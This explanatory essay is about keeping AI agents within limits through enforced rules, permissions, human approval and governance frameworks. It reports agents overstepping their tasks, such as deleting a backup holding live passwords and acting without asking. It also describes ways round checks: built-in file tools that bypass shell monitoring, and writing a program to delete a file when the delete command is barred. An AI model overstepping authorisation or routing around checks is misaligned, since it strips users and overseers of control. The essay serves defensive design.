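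A fixed rule guarantees only what it states. A limit of £100 per refund doesn't stop an agent from issuing 500 wrong refunds of £100 and losing £50,000. A company that wants to limit its total loss needs a second rule, such as a daily maximum.

The checker also has to cover every way an agent can act. Qu and colleagues found, when they built a system to record what coding agents did, that monitoring the shell wasn't enough, because agents also read and edit files with built-in tools that bypass it. A checker that covered only the shell would miss the same actions. Commands can also have indirect effects. For example, an agent barred from using the delete command could write and run a short program that deletes the file.

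Listing what an agent may do is therefore safer than listing what it may not do, because the developer doesn't have to foresee every harmful action. Withholding the access that a harmful action requires is safer still. If the agent's database password allows only reading, the database will reject a deletion no matter which program sends it.

Some actions are acceptable with one argument and harmful with another. Qu and colleagues give the example of sending code to a shared project. The user's authorisation covers sending it to a separate branch, where others can review it, but not straight to the main version. A checker can tell these apart by reading the branch name.

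### Order of steps

To enforce a rule about order, the checker also needs a record of what has already happened. For the rule "no refund before an identity check", it can mark each conversation as "not verified" at the start. It changes the mark to "verified" only when the identity service confirms the customer, and it blocks every refund until then.

The model must not be able to change this record itself. If the software marked a customer as verified whenever the agent wrote "I have confirmed your identity", the rule would be no stronger than an instruction, because the model can write that sentence without checking. The record also has to name the verified customer, or the agent could verify one person and refund another.

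An enforced rule guarantees that an agent checks a person's identity before paying a refund, but it doesn't guarantee that the result of the check is right. If an agent that relies on instructions skips the check in 1% of 10,000 refunds, it pays 100 people without verifying them. An enforced rule reduces this number to zero. But if the identity service wrongly approves one person in 1,000, about 10 of the 10,000 refunds may still go to the wrong people.

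Blocking can't make an agent do its job, either. An agent that never issues a refund satisfies the rule, even if it turns away every customer who is owed money. To guarantee that a step happens, the software has to start it without waiting for the model to choose it, for example by running the identity check at the start of every conversation.

### Meaning

No program can decide in general whether a refund is fair. A developer can write rules for parts of the question, such as how much the customer paid, how long ago, and how many refunds they have already had. These rules are easy to enforce but will sometimes give the wrong answer. For example, a rule against refunds after 30 days wrongly turns down every customer whose parcel arrived on day 31, whereas an agent's decisions in such cases would vary.

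Even a routine request can require an agent to judge what a file's contents mean. In one of Qu and colleagues' tasks, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old backup with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agent products deleted the backup. A rule against deleting files would have saved it but prevented the tidying. A rule could have protected the backup and still allowed the tidying only if someone had marked the backup as valuable in advance.

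Sorting actions by their consequences has the same problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a study in which people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's goals and seven went beyond them. The permission rules covered four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Each of the first three kinds included both necessary and excessive actions, so a rule that always allowed or always blocked that kind would have been wrong for some actions.

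A second model can judge meaning, but then the decision depends on probabilities again. Zhang and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to judge whether agents had overstepped, and it agreed with a person on 97 of 100 runs. That is accurate enough to estimate how often agents overstep on average, but if the same model had to approve 10,000 actions with the same accuracy, it would disagree with a person about 300 times.

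The fixed tests that Qu and colleagues used also made errors. In 50 sampled runs that a person also checked, the tests caught every violation, but about a quarter of the runs they flagged were false alarms. All the false alarms came from one type of task with a badly written test, which the team could correct. A developer can find and fix a faulty rule more easily than a faulty judgement by a model. But Qu and colleagues had to leave out tasks whose limits they couldn't list beforehand, and those are the tasks where a company would most need judgement.

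### What asking costs

When software can't decide, it can stop and ask a person. Qu and colleagues compared four agent products on 500 tasks, using the same three models in each product. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped much less often than the three products with more permissive settings.

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
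| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

OpenHands also completed the largest share of tasks, so asking for permission doesn't seem to have reduced how many it finished. However, its figures leave out runs that timed out. If waiting for an answer caused some of those timeouts, asking reduced completion more than the figures suggest. The products also differ in more than their permission settings, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from asking.

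Zhang and colleagues found much smaller differences between harnesses, with average overstepping rates of 18.1% to 19.7% across three harnesses, including OpenHands. This may be because they gave all three the same way to contact the user and blocked nothing. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. The link remained after the researchers accounted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject, but agents may have asked more often on tasks where the limits were easier to notice.

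Too many questions make an agent tiresome, but users seem to complain more about too few. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted users' reports of failures by type. Agents went beyond the intended task in 498 reports and took serious steps without asking in 276, while only 81 concerned needless requests for permission. These numbers reflect how agents behave now, and needless requests could easily become the most common complaint if every agent asked before every step.

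People who approve hundreds of requests a day may also stop reading them. An agent that takes 200 actions in an eight-hour day and asks about each one needs an approval about every two and a half minutes. If it asks only about the 5% that are hard to reverse, the person gets ten requests and can examine each one.

### The case for fixed rules

Salesforce, which sells customer-service agents to companies, presents control as a series of levels. Kharrat and van Leuken, who direct product management for its agent platform, Agentforce, describe six:

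1. The agent chooses actions by matching the request to short descriptions.
2. Written instructions guide its choices.
3. The agent draws on company data.
4. Variables store facts such as order details during a conversation.
5. Conventional programs carry out the actions.
6. A script fixes parts of the decision process itself.

Kharrat and van Leuken argue that a business process has to give results that meet fixed requirements, and that a language model alone can't ensure this. At the first five levels they describe, the model decides which tool to use. At the sixth, a developer can write steps that the agent must follow whatever the user says, such as a mandatory identity check. Kharrat and van Leuken, who have a product to sell, promise "absolute precision" at this level. That is true of the scripted steps but not of whatever the model does between them.

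Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), engineers without a product to sell, make a similar case in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while giving the agent as little authority as untrusted software. They consider a written procedure insufficient and want companies to turn it into permissions and independent checks "that the agent cannot waive".

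Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, advises organisations to give an agent only the tools and data it needs. For example, a coding assistant with access to up-to-date documentation may not need to search the web. The framework also recommends running risky tasks in closed environments, having a way to take a faulty agent offline, and requiring human approval for irreversible actions such as payments and permanent deletions. Users generally shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

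The January version is less clear about the difference between instructions and rules. It treats an agent instructed to follow a detailed procedure as more limited in its decisions, but the agent can still depart from the procedure if it is only text in the prompt. IMDA updated the framework on 20 May 2026. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the new version distinguishes structural, rule-based controls from controls that rely on a model or a prompt. This distinction helps a company better decide which risks it can leave to instructions.

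### The loss of flexibility

The main objection to fixed rules is that they take away what made the agent useful. Kharrat and van Leuken acknowledge that determinism clashes with an agent's autonomy. An agent whose every step followed a script would have the same weakness as companies' older chatbots, which followed fixed decision trees and failed whenever a customer said something the designers hadn't expected. A tree with only ten yes-or-no questions has 1,024 possible paths, and nobody can write a good response for each one in advance.

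They respond by combining the two, with scripted steps before and after a free conversation. The support agent could discuss a problem in any words and order, but the refund tool would stay locked until the identity check had succeeded. The developer then needs rules only for the few actions that can do serious harm, rather than for every possible conversation. In the example above, one rule about refunds covers all 1,024 paths.

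This reply is convincing for customer service, where the harmful actions are few and each has its own tool. It is less convincing for agents with general-purpose tools. A coding agent can do almost anything through a shell, and IMDA notes that an agent that controls a whole computer can do anything a person could do with it. A checker can't always predict what a command will do, and one strict enough to block every risky command would also block much of the agent's ordinary work.

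Fixed permissions also work poorly when an agent's needs change during a task. IMDA observes that most current systems set permissions in advance, while agents in complex situations need permissions that vary with context and risk. An agent fixing a website might need to read customer records for one step but not afterwards. Software can grant access for that step alone, but either the model or a person has to decide when the step begins. The model can request access it doesn't need, while leaving the decision to a person makes the agent wait.

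For general tools, a developer can limit the damage a command can do instead of judging each command. If an agent works on a copy of a database, it can try anything, including deleting all the data, because the developer can make a new copy. This keeps most of the agent's flexibility, but someone still has to apply the finished changes to the live database, and that step needs its own check.
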